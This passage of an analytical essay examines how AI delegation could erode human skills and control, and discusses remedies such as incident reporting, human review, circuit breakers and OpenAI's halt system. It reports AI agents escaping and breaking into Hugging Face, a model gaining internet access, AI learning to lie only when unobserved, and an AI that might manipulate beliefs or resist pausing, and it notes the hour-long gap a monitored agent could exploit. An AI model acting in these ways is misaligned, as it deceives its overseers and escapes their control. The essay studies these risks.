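Recovery then takes about as long as the loss did. This table uses the model's standard forgetting rate, β = 0.03, and assumes that people delegate everything during the loss and nothing during the recovery:

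| Change in skill | Units of time |
|---|---|
| Loss from 100% to 50% | 23 |
| Loss from 100% to 1% | 154 |
| Recovery from 1% to 50% | 78 |
| Recovery from 1% to 99% | 168 |

The model's time unit is unspecified, so it could be a week or a year. If the rates fitted to the school data are yearly, recovering from 1% to half would take about 300 years. But at those rates, people would fall to 1% only after more than 1,100 years of complete delegation.

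Real skills may also stop fading long before they reach zero. The psychologist Harry Bahrick (1984) tested more than 700 people who had studied Spanish at school, some of them 50 years earlier. Their knowledge declined for three to six years and then changed little for decades. The model doesn't include this leveling off, so it probably exaggerates how much skill people lose over a working life. It also can't represent what happens when those people retire and nobody replaces them.

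### Delegation that doesn't stop

The recovery times above assume that people stop delegating, but in the model they never do. Suppose AI breaks down completely, so that K is 0, when people have 1% of their skill and delegate 99% of their tasks. In the second equation, the sign of γ(K − H) + δD determines whether delegation rises or falls. With both γ and δ at their standard value of 0.5, the expression equals −0.005 + 0.495, or 0.49. Delegation therefore keeps rising even though AI can't do any of the work, because people follow everybody else in delegating.

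The permanent collapse therefore comes from an assumption about imitation and has little to do with the limits of human learning. Real people would notice if the AI stopped working and was no longer treating their patients. The assumption makes more sense while AI still works, because a firm that went back to slower human work could lose its customers to rivals that kept using AI. In that case, the same pressure that made firms delegate keeps skill low, so recovery would require somebody to change the incentives as well as pay for training.

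The equations also suggest that a little practice may not be enough. Skill that has fallen close to zero grows substantially only if α(1 − D) is greater than βD. At the standard rates, that means people must do more than 37.5% of the work themselves. If they did 20% and delegated the rest, their skill would settle below 1%. The simulations give less pessimistic results, partly because they assume that AI can do only about 70% of tasks. If people did all of the other 30%, plus a fifth of what AI could do, they would be doing 44% of the work, and their skill would slowly climb to about 26%.

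These percentages are only as reliable as the model. The general point is more believable: a person needs enough practice to learn faster than they forget, and one session a month may not be enough for a demanding skill.

People could also use the time that AI saves them to become good at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. Total skill rose slightly while AI could perform only one of them, but both collapsed once AI could perform both.

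### Skills that people have recovered

Organisations have abandoned skills and later wanted them back. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was far easier and more accurate. The academy brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. Reviving it took little effort because many serving officers had learned the method when they were young, the textbooks and instruments still existed, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

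Recovering the process for making a secret material in some US nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, was much harder. The government stopped making Fogbank in 1989 and later dismantled the plant. When it decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left, according to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Engineers built a new plant and followed the records they had, but the material didn't come out right. They eventually discovered that Fogbank needed an impurity in one of its ingredients, which the old process had left in and modern purification removed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew wouldn't have included this. The government succeeded in 2008, after spending $69 million on the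 problem.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) examined whether the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons could disappear. They interviewed American weapons designers and found that much of the work depended on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. New designers learned it over years of working beside experienced ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a generation stopped designing weapons, this knowledge would die out, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it. Britain's experience suggests that this would be slow but possible. British scientists had helped to build the first American bombs, but Britain still needed more than five years, from 1947 to 1952, to build and test its own.

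Recovery is much easier while at least a few experts remain. Suppose a country needs 10,000 surgeons who can operate without AI and has only 50. If each can train two more every five years and nobody retires, the number triples every five years and passes 10,000 after 25 years. Starting with five surgeons would take 35 years, just ten years longer. But if no experts remained, people would have to rediscover whatever nobody had written down.

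AI could shorten these periods. It could record how experts work while they are still practicing, then teach far more students than those experts could. But a country that wanted human surgeons again because it no longer trusted its AI might not want that AI to train them.

### Giving up a skill in advance

People may also stop learning a skill because they expect AI to make it worthless, which is sometimes called anticipatory disinvestment. This may have begun in computing. Enrolment in US computer science programmes fell in 2026, though fear of AI may not be the only reason. A decline among graduate students would make recovery hardest, since many university teachers are trained in graduate programmes.

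A student may have good reason not to study engineering, especially if there are few jobs for beginners. But students who choose another degree in 2026 won't be experienced engineers in 2036. If AI turns out to need more human supervision than students now expect, employers will face a shortage of engineers years after the decisions that caused it.

A decline in the number of people learning a skill can reverse. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science majors at US research universities roughly halved between 2000 and 2007, according to the Computing Research Association's annual survey. It later rose well above its old peak. The universities still had their teachers, and employers wanted programmers again. A decline that leaves most of the teachers in place is far from irreversible. A longer decline would be more serious if employers never wanted those skills again.

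In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes that governments could cross a "reversibility threshold", beyond which their institutions can't rebuild human ability through their normal processes. Rebuilding would still be possible, but it would need so much money for so long that a government would always get better value by spending more on AI. This is a kind of hysteresis, since regaining the ability costs much more than giving it up did.

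The idea is plausible, but Sahoo's model doesn't show that such a threshold exists. In each period, the model multiplies human capacity by

1 − δD − α

δ is the rate of loss from delegation, D is again the share delegated, and α is an additional rate of loss that applies only when capacity goes unused. The equation has no term for training or recovery, so capacity can never grow. With Sahoo's main values of 8% and 9% a year for the two rates, complete delegation and disuse would leave 6% of capacity after 15 years. He finds that institutions reach the threshold after 8 to 50 years, depending on the values. They would eventually reach any threshold, because capacity in the model only declines.

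Sahoo also cites the US federal budget. By his classification, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and didn't recover when the economy did. He says these amounts were about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent trillions of dollars in both years. Even if the dollar amounts are correct, a smaller budget doesn't show that officials lost the ability to plan.

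### When recovery is slow, costly or impossible

A five-year recovery may be fast enough to change a country's direction but too slow to help in an emergency. If a hospital's AI fails, its patients immediately need doctors who can manage without it. The Norwegian results are encouraging on this point because those doctors could work without AI soon after they gave it up. A hospital that had trained a generation of doctors with AI that supplied the answers might have nobody who could work without it.

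Recovering a skill is harder once the experts have gone, and if people also have nothing to compare their results with, they may be unable to confirm that they have recovered it. The engineers who remade Fogbank had old warheads to examine. Nobody has a sample of Greek fire, the weapon that Byzantine ships used to burn enemy fleets, and its makers kept the recipe secret until it was lost. Modern chemists can make something that burns at least as well, but they can't know whether it is the same substance. For most practical purposes that doesn't matter, but it would for a skill such as judging whether a welfare decision is fair, if the only surviving examples were decisions that AI had made.

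Regaining old skills may also not be enough if the systems have changed. Former caseworkers could return to the benefits office and relearn the housing rules within months, because the rules and the applicants would be much the same. But programmers who returned to a company after AI had developed its software for 15 years might find millions of lines of code that no person had read, written in a style no person had used. Even if they regained all their old skills, they could still be unable to run the system. They would then have to learn it from the AI that built it, or replace it with a simpler one that people could understand. Replacing it might give them back control, but the company's customers would have to do without some of the features they had before.

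## Would societies notice and turn back in time?

People who depend on AI-built systems might accept simpler ones if they learned the drawbacks of the complicated ones early enough. Several critics of the gradual-disempowerment argument expect people to learn this before the human experts have retired. They think people would repair the systems, fight over them or shut them down. Events in 2026 offer some evidence of how people react.

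### Can a society stay half in control?

In Christiano's scenario, people live for years with AI systems that work well enough to keep but pursue measurable goals instead of what people care about. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman called such intermediate scenarios "unstable". He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI, which largely tries to do what its users want, to use it immediately to build better-aligned AI and to fix existing problems such as social media feeds designed to maximise clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. He allowed that outcomes could differ between countries, with AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI remains under human control.

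Shulman's argument is stronger for problems that people can't fix than for problems they don't want to fix. In the benefits office, an honest agent could quickly find every wrongful refusal, but somebody would have to tell it to look. The ministers responsible for Robodebt kept the scheme going long after they could have ended it, and social media companies could already rank posts differently if they were willing to accept fewer clicks.

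SoerenMind, another commenter, argued that if people ask imperfect AI systems to design better ones, the imperfect systems may aim at the wrong thing in that task too. People could protect themselves by accepting only designs they can check. But if they can check work that difficult, supervising AI was probably never very hard.

Christiano agreed that the half-controlled period might be brief, because he expected dangerous AI to arrive shortly before a burst of much faster technological change. He was less hopeful that people would notice the problem during that period. He wrote that videos of the AI's actions might still look fine, and that recognising the problem would require understanding facts "beyond human comprehension".

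An unstable situation can also last a long time. Suppose we score a society's control from 0 to 100, with a tipping point at 50, and the score's distance from that point doubles every five years. A society that starts at 51 would reach full control in 28 years, and one that starts at 49 would lose all control in the same time. After 14 years, the two would be at 57 and 43, and their citizens might not notice much difference.

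### Revolts, strikes and divided countries

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include self-reinforcing feedback but leave out corrective feedback. The societies they describe therefore slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects real people to interpret what is happening to them, form groups and fight. People who earn their living from AI might defend it, while those who have lost jobs or autonomy organise against them. Countries would also respond differently, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly. People would lose influence worldwide only if all of these institutions failed to prevent it.

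People may even react to AI that doesn't exist yet. A forecast that AI will disempower people could provoke the opposition that prevents that outcome. Jedlička calls such a reaction a "social singularity" if it becomes strong enough to redirect AI development.

His historical examples had mixed results. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their jobs. The government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and employers kept their machines. In the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. The courts punished them harshly too. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that many farmers didn't bring the machines back for years. The machines saved little money, and farmers still needed the labourers at harvest.

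American screenwriters were in a similarly strong position in 2023, because studios couldn't make most of their programmes without them. They struck for 148 days and won limits on studios' use of AI. AI had replaced hardly any writers by then, so they were reacting to a gradual change they expected.

Jedlička overstates his case slightly, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies profiting from replacing people will spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. They expect opposition to lose, and Jedlička gives no probability that it would win. He also concedes that societies that escaped past technological traps may have been lucky, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that drift could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. His objection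 is therefore a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome.

### When opposition comes too late

Opposition has to come while people still have enough leverage to force a change of course. Suppose they start with 100 units of leverage, such as the ability to disrupt the economy by refusing to work, and need 40 to force a change. If automation removes a tenth of what is left each year, they have a little under nine years to act.

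Now suppose they organise only when they learn that half of their leverage is gone. It takes 6.6 years to lose that half. If the news takes two years to reach them, they still have 40.5 units and narrowly succeed. If it takes five years, they have less than 30 units and can no longer reverse the loss by organising, however angry they are.

AI companies' staff are currently the people best placed to slow AI development, because their scarce skills give them unusual leverage. But they may be among the first to become less necessary to that development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September.

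### Warning shots and slow harms

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2022 that early failures, which he called warning shots, could prompt people to correct AI before the stakes became too high. Weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at judging when people will catch them. If AI tends to lie, escape from test environments or take resources without permission, people should therefore see this behavior first in systems they can still control.

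Carlsmith doubted that warnings would be enough. Developers who penalise a system whenever they catch it lying may teach it to lie only when they won't catch it. More capable systems may also misbehave less often where people can see it, which could make an unsolved problem look solved. Even developers who understood the danger might continue for profit or to keep up with rivals. He pointed out that global warming was still getting worse, even though a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and scientists began to reach a consensus on warming in the 1980s.

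He was writing about AI that seeks power, which might do something alarming, but gradual drift might never produce an alarming event. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

But slow damage can alarm people if somebody measures it. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody could see or feel the loss. In 1985, British scientists using instruments on the ground reported a large drop in ozone over Antarctica each spring. Software had flagged similar readings from a NASA satellite as possible errors. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals, and the ozone layer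 is slowly recovering.

That correction was easier than correcting a loss of human influence would be, because only a few companies made most of the chemicals and they could sell substitutes. Scientists also agreed on how to measure ozone, whereas nobody has an equivalent measure of how much influence people have over their institutions.

### What people reacted to in 2026

OpenAI itself used the term "warning shot" for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), agents had started breaking loose inside the company in May, OpenAI began to disclose what had happened only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and his coauthors strongly oppose building superintelligent AI, but the late disclosure they describe fits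 the pattern of the Medicare breach.

The break-in and other events led to some unusually strong reactions:

| Reaction | What came before it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,100 AI company employees sign the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July | Growing automation of AI research | Several company leaders call for more caution |
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training in August | The Hugging Face break-in | Training resumes |
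| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | A research model gains limited internet access | Training resumes without live internet access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| California sues OpenAI in November | The Hugging Face break-in | No judgment yet |
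| Australia plans tighter AI rules | The Medicare breach | Rules still at the planning stage |

Four of the six followed an incident. The shelved model is the most encouraging case because OpenAI found the problem before release and acted before anyone outside the company was harmed. Only the employees' letter was mainly a response to a trend. Its signatories wanted governments to help control the pace of automated AI development, which is a different concern from people's declining influence over companies and public offices.

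The reactions also did little to slow the industry as a whole. OpenAI's autumn pause lasted 11 days. The 2026 capital spending plans that Fortune reported for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft total as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Money already spent on data centres gives investors, builders and local governments a reason to oppose later restrictions, so some of the AI loyalists Jedlička describes may already exist.

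The public is less enthusiastic. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. They are reacting to gradual growth, and their opposition suggests that the industry's wealth hasn't won it public approval. But neighbours can see a data centre and read the price of electricity on their bills, so we can't infer from their opposition whether they would notice AI agents taking over the decisions in a benefits office.

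Some AI executives seem to expect a sudden event to provoke the strongest reaction. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. They reportedly believed that no regulation could pass yet, and were briefing members of Congress to influence the rules that would follow a catastrophe. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable. If the report is accurate, the companies take a possible backlash seriously and are already trying to shape its results, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

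Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects much of AI governance to be built "in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he adds that one urgent matter after another makes it hard to think about longer-term questions. Rules that legislators write after a cyberattack will probably focus on cyberattacks. They could still help incidentally with drift if they required companies to keep records or report failures.

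Perhaps people haven't reacted to drift because there has been little of it so far. Ball argues that someone who knew five or ten years ago what today's AI could do would probably have predicted much more unemployment and disempowerment than we see. He acknowledges that this could change if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones. In 2026, people responded to incidents within weeks, but whether they would respond to a serious, gradual loss of influence is still untested.

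### Has humanity ever been in control?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, questions on the Effective Altruism Forum whether people have this kind of control to lose. Nobody decided that farming would gradually replace hunting and gathering, or that states, widespread slavery and more disease would come with it. Nobody chose the modern world as a whole either. He argues that no generation really chooses the future as long as societies face strong competition or a lot of random drift.

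He suggests three clearer versions of the worry:

- Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating and then making some things permanent.

All of these could happen even if AI did roughly what its users intended. Garfinkel compares a missed chance to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology, which failed much more because of politics than engineering. He also notes that missing the chance would be bad only if the people who took it would have chosen a better future than the one that happened instead.

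Commenters replied that humanity could lose the potential to control its future even if it had never used that potential. One proposed that AI will take control one way or another, which would make the transition "our first and last opportunity" to shape what follows. The commenter acknowledged that this claim is stronger than Garfinkel's and therefore less likely to be true.

Garfinkel's objection works well against the idea that humanity is now steering its long-run future and might stop. It is a weaker reason to think people have little to lose, because they can correct particular results without choosing the direction of history. No one planned industrial society, but governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and Deanna Amato's lawyers helped end Robodebt. His comparison with *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world, illustrates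 the difference. Those people may have almost as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives.

### The November 2026 dispute

Some people think humanity should eventually hand control to AI on purpose. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls this view "handoverism" and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander supporting it. Alexander wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how people could ever be sure the AI was benevolent, and how most of humanity would consent.

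Ball believes many people in the AI industry have accepted such a future without necessarily wanting it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", he said in his Harvard lecture. Ball himself said, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy".

The disagreement became a public dispute on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to driverless cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

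Mills contrasted these views with recent statements by leaders of rival companies. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

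Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him. Axios stood by its reporting.

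In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's disavowal consistent with his earlier public statements, but thinks that neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a workable plan for keeping people in charge. Mowshowitz considers every alternative to handover at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

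Amodei's stated position is very close to OpenAI's. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future". Both OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, also sell systems that take over more and more work. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle". He thinks that in practice organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it", whatever their original goals.

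Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction works less well for the benefits office than for a car, because refusing one application is a task, but deciding 2,000 a month is a large part of running housing policy. An official could follow Amodei's rule at every step, handing over only tasks, and still end up with little say over who gets housing support.

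### Does it count as a loss if people chose it?

People can consent to their own disempowerment, because disempowerment depends on what they can still do. But if they can take back the power to make a decision, they haven't lost their influence over it. Parliaments, for example, let central banks set interest rates and can change the law if they dislike the results. Handing decisions to AI could similarly be a form of delegation if people can take that power back.

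It would have to be revocable in practice. People would need to find out if the results were bad, hold a vote that the AI and its operators would respect, and have somebody able to take over the work.

Newfoundland, a self-governing dominion of the British Empire, tried something similar with human rulers after the Depression left it close to bankruptcy. In 1933, its legislature agreed to suspend self-government without holding a referendum, and a commission appointed by Britain took over the next year. Britain promised to restore self-government once the country could support itself and its people asked for it. Wartime spending had balanced the budget by the early 1940s, but Britain didn't hold a vote on the country's future until 1948, when Newfoundlanders narrowly chose to join Canada. They got to choose years after the financial crisis had ended, and only because a foreign government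 kept its promise.

A permanent handover would be disempowerment even if a large majority voted for it, and it would bind people who voted against it and people born later. Whether it would be wrong depends partly on how much self-government matters to people who are otherwise doing well. Vie McCoy, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in December, thinks it matters a great deal. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) quotes McCoy summarizing the danger as "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)", meaning the chance that people end up well kept but not free, not the chance that they die.

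If an AI governed as well as Alexander hopes, people would have good reason to keep renewing its authority, and keeping the right to end that authority might do little harm. Keeping the right usable would take more effort, because some people would have to keep practising work that the AI did better. A frightened or badly informed public might also remove a good AI. A supporter of permanent handover therefore has to argue that this effort and these mistakes would outweigh the benefit of being able to remove a bad AI.

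## What could shorten the distance or keep a way back open?

To remove a bad AI, people have to find out what it is doing, judge it correctly, act before the damage is done, and have something to go back to. Most proposed remedies help with only one of these. For example, a benefits office could receive perfect reports on its AI agents and still have nobody left who could do the agents' work.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

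Some laws now set deadlines for reporting serious AI failures. The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident after they learn of it, or 10 days if someone has died. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

These deadlines start when the company learns of the problem. In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline would have cut OpenAI's 83-day delay by only 14 days, because most of the delay came before the company found the breach. Deadlines might even discourage companies from searching their records, since they only have to report problems they know about.

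US aviation regulators reduced a similar problem by protecting people who come forward. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send confidential safety reports to NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An equivalent rule for AI could require companies to search a sample of their agents' records every month, and regulators could be more lenient about failures the companies found themselves.

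The best evidence that compulsory reporting reduces harm comes from US state laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) found that these laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. Customers who heard about a breach could protect themselves, for instance by closing an account. A woman wrongly refused housing support already knows about the refusal, but she also needs to know that 59 other people got the same letter. A report would therefore help her only if it reached the public or a lawyer who could challenge the rule.

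### Measuring people's influence

Drift may never produce an incident, so incident reports are a poor way to detect it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking it with statistics such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular culture that it produces. They also suggest measuring how complex laws have become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Most of these measures would need clearer definitions. For example, if a manager approves a plan that AI wrote, statisticians would need a rule for whether to count the decision as AI's.

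Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations, and treats a fall as a sign that they are losing the ability to do so. But challenges also fall when AI makes fewer mistakes, and they rise when chatbots make appeals easier to write. The rate is therefore hard to interpret unless somebody also checks how many of the decisions were wrong.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes building the measurement into AI itself. The AI's only goal would be to manage people's power well. It would use a model of the world, including how people behave, to estimate how able each person is to achieve many possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes how to combine these estimates, first across each person's goals, then across people, and finally across future times. The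 AI would then tend to choose actions that lead to a higher total.

The way the AI combines people's power can change which policy it chooses. Suppose one policy gives two tenants 4 units of power each, and another gives them 8 and 1. An AI that added the numbers would choose the second policy, by 9 to 8. If it added their square roots, which gives more weight to people with little power, it would choose the first, by 4 to about 3.8.

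Heitzig and Potham analysed simple situations and ran an experiment in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. They expect an AI designed to increase people's total power to ask for confirmation before it causes irreversible change. But they also expect that it might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused if this increased their total power, and they are unsure whether that would be undesirable. The AI would be dangerous if it estimated people's power wrongly. Flawed training could give it what they call "wishful thinking" about how people behave. For example, it might assume that every refused applicant can manage an appeal, conclude that refusals barely reduce people's power, and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

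### Requiring a person to check

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current as of 27 July 2026, developers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement.

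These requirements don't apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them to uses such as benefits decisions from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the requirements partly because European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for writing the technical standards. They had published only one by October.

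Article 14 sets no minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch, and there is good reason to doubt that they catch most of them. Ben Green (2022) compared the assumptions behind 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such systems, and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen (2019), people who saw an algorithm's predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't reliably judge how accurate it was. The participants were online workers, so trained judges and loan officers might do better.

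Green also argued that requiring human review can make a bad system look safe enough to use. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful results, and shouldn't be used to avoid responsibility. It cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure. A caseworker with 90 seconds per file could easily be blamed in this way.

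Teaching reviewers about automation bias may not help if their workload or the design of their screens causes it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that supply AI and doesn't adequately address such causes. The organisation using the system usually decides how many files each reviewer must check.

Green proposes that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Airport security services already test their screeners by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. A benefits office could similarly plant 50 wrongly refused applications among its files each month. If the reviewers caught 20 of these, they would be catching about 40% of mistakes. If they also found 12 real mistakes, there would probably be about 30 in total, including 18 they missed. This estimate works only if the planted mistakes resemble the real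 ones, so it can't reveal a kind of mistake nobody has thought of.

### Using AI to check AI

AI can help reviewers by reading far more than they can. An office could ask a second AI to check all 2,000 applications and explain which decisions look doubtful. A caseworker could then spend her day on the 80 it flagged.

There is some evidence that AI models can help people find mistakes. Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in computer code. It caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Human reviewers who used the model found about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. Code suits this kind of help because a programmer can often confirm a reported bug by running the program.

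The second AI is also a new intermediary, since the caseworker will probably never see the other 1,920 files. If both AI systems treat a mismatched address as a sign of fraud, the second will approve all sixty wrongful refusals. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. So buying the second AI from a different company helps less than it might seem.

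A better protection is to give the second AI different evidence. It could phone refused applicants or compare the decisions with later tribunal rulings. The caseworker could also read a few randomly chosen files each week that neither AI flagged, to look for problems that both missed.

### Pausing a system that is moving too fast

Slowing a system down gives people more time to act on the feedback they have. In the simplest delay equation, a correction can work only if the delay is shorter than 1/a, where a is the rate at which the problem grows. Halving the growth rate doubles this limit.

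Stock exchanges have the most experience with automatic pauses, like the five-second one that helped end the flash crash. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The 7% pause took effect on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but prices sometimes kept falling, and on 16 March the index closed down 12%.

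China fared much worse. In January 2016, it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers blamed the small gap between the thresholds, since investors who saw the market nearing a 7% fall had a reason to sell before they were locked in. A badly designed pause can therefore speed up a sell-off.

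An office could build a similar breaker for AI, but it would catch sudden failures better than gradual drift. Suppose the agents' refusals rise by 2% every month, and the system pauses if they exceed the average of the previous 12 months by 50%. Refusals would never be more than about 13% above that average, because the average would rise with them. After five years they would have more than tripled without triggering a pause. Comparing each month with the average for a fixed year before the office began using the agents would catch this rise after about 21 months, though the office would sometimes have to explain increases that had nothing to do with AI.

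### OpenAI's halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to track its research models and stop their output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. If the control system itself fails, model output stops too.

Someone still has to decide to use it. In August, TechSpot reported that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and would pause the activity if it couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. If both stages took the full 30 minutes, a model could keep running for about an hour after the first detection. An agent that acted every two seconds could take 1,800 actions in that time. OpenAI also estimated that the monitoring would use computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. A less careful rival could save that computing power by skipping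 the monitoring.

Stopping an agent doesn't restore a deleted database or recall a sent email. A faster halt wouldn't have helped in the Medicare case either, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach for weeks. The control system covers research, so it wouldn't stop the agents in a customer's benefits office. The office would need a separate way to stop them, and someone to process 2,000 applications a month once they were stopped.

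### A wait before AI builds better AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would slow AI development. They would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit independent evaluators. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

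The wait would give evaluators time to examine each major model before it helped build the next one, but it might have little effect on the overall pace. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

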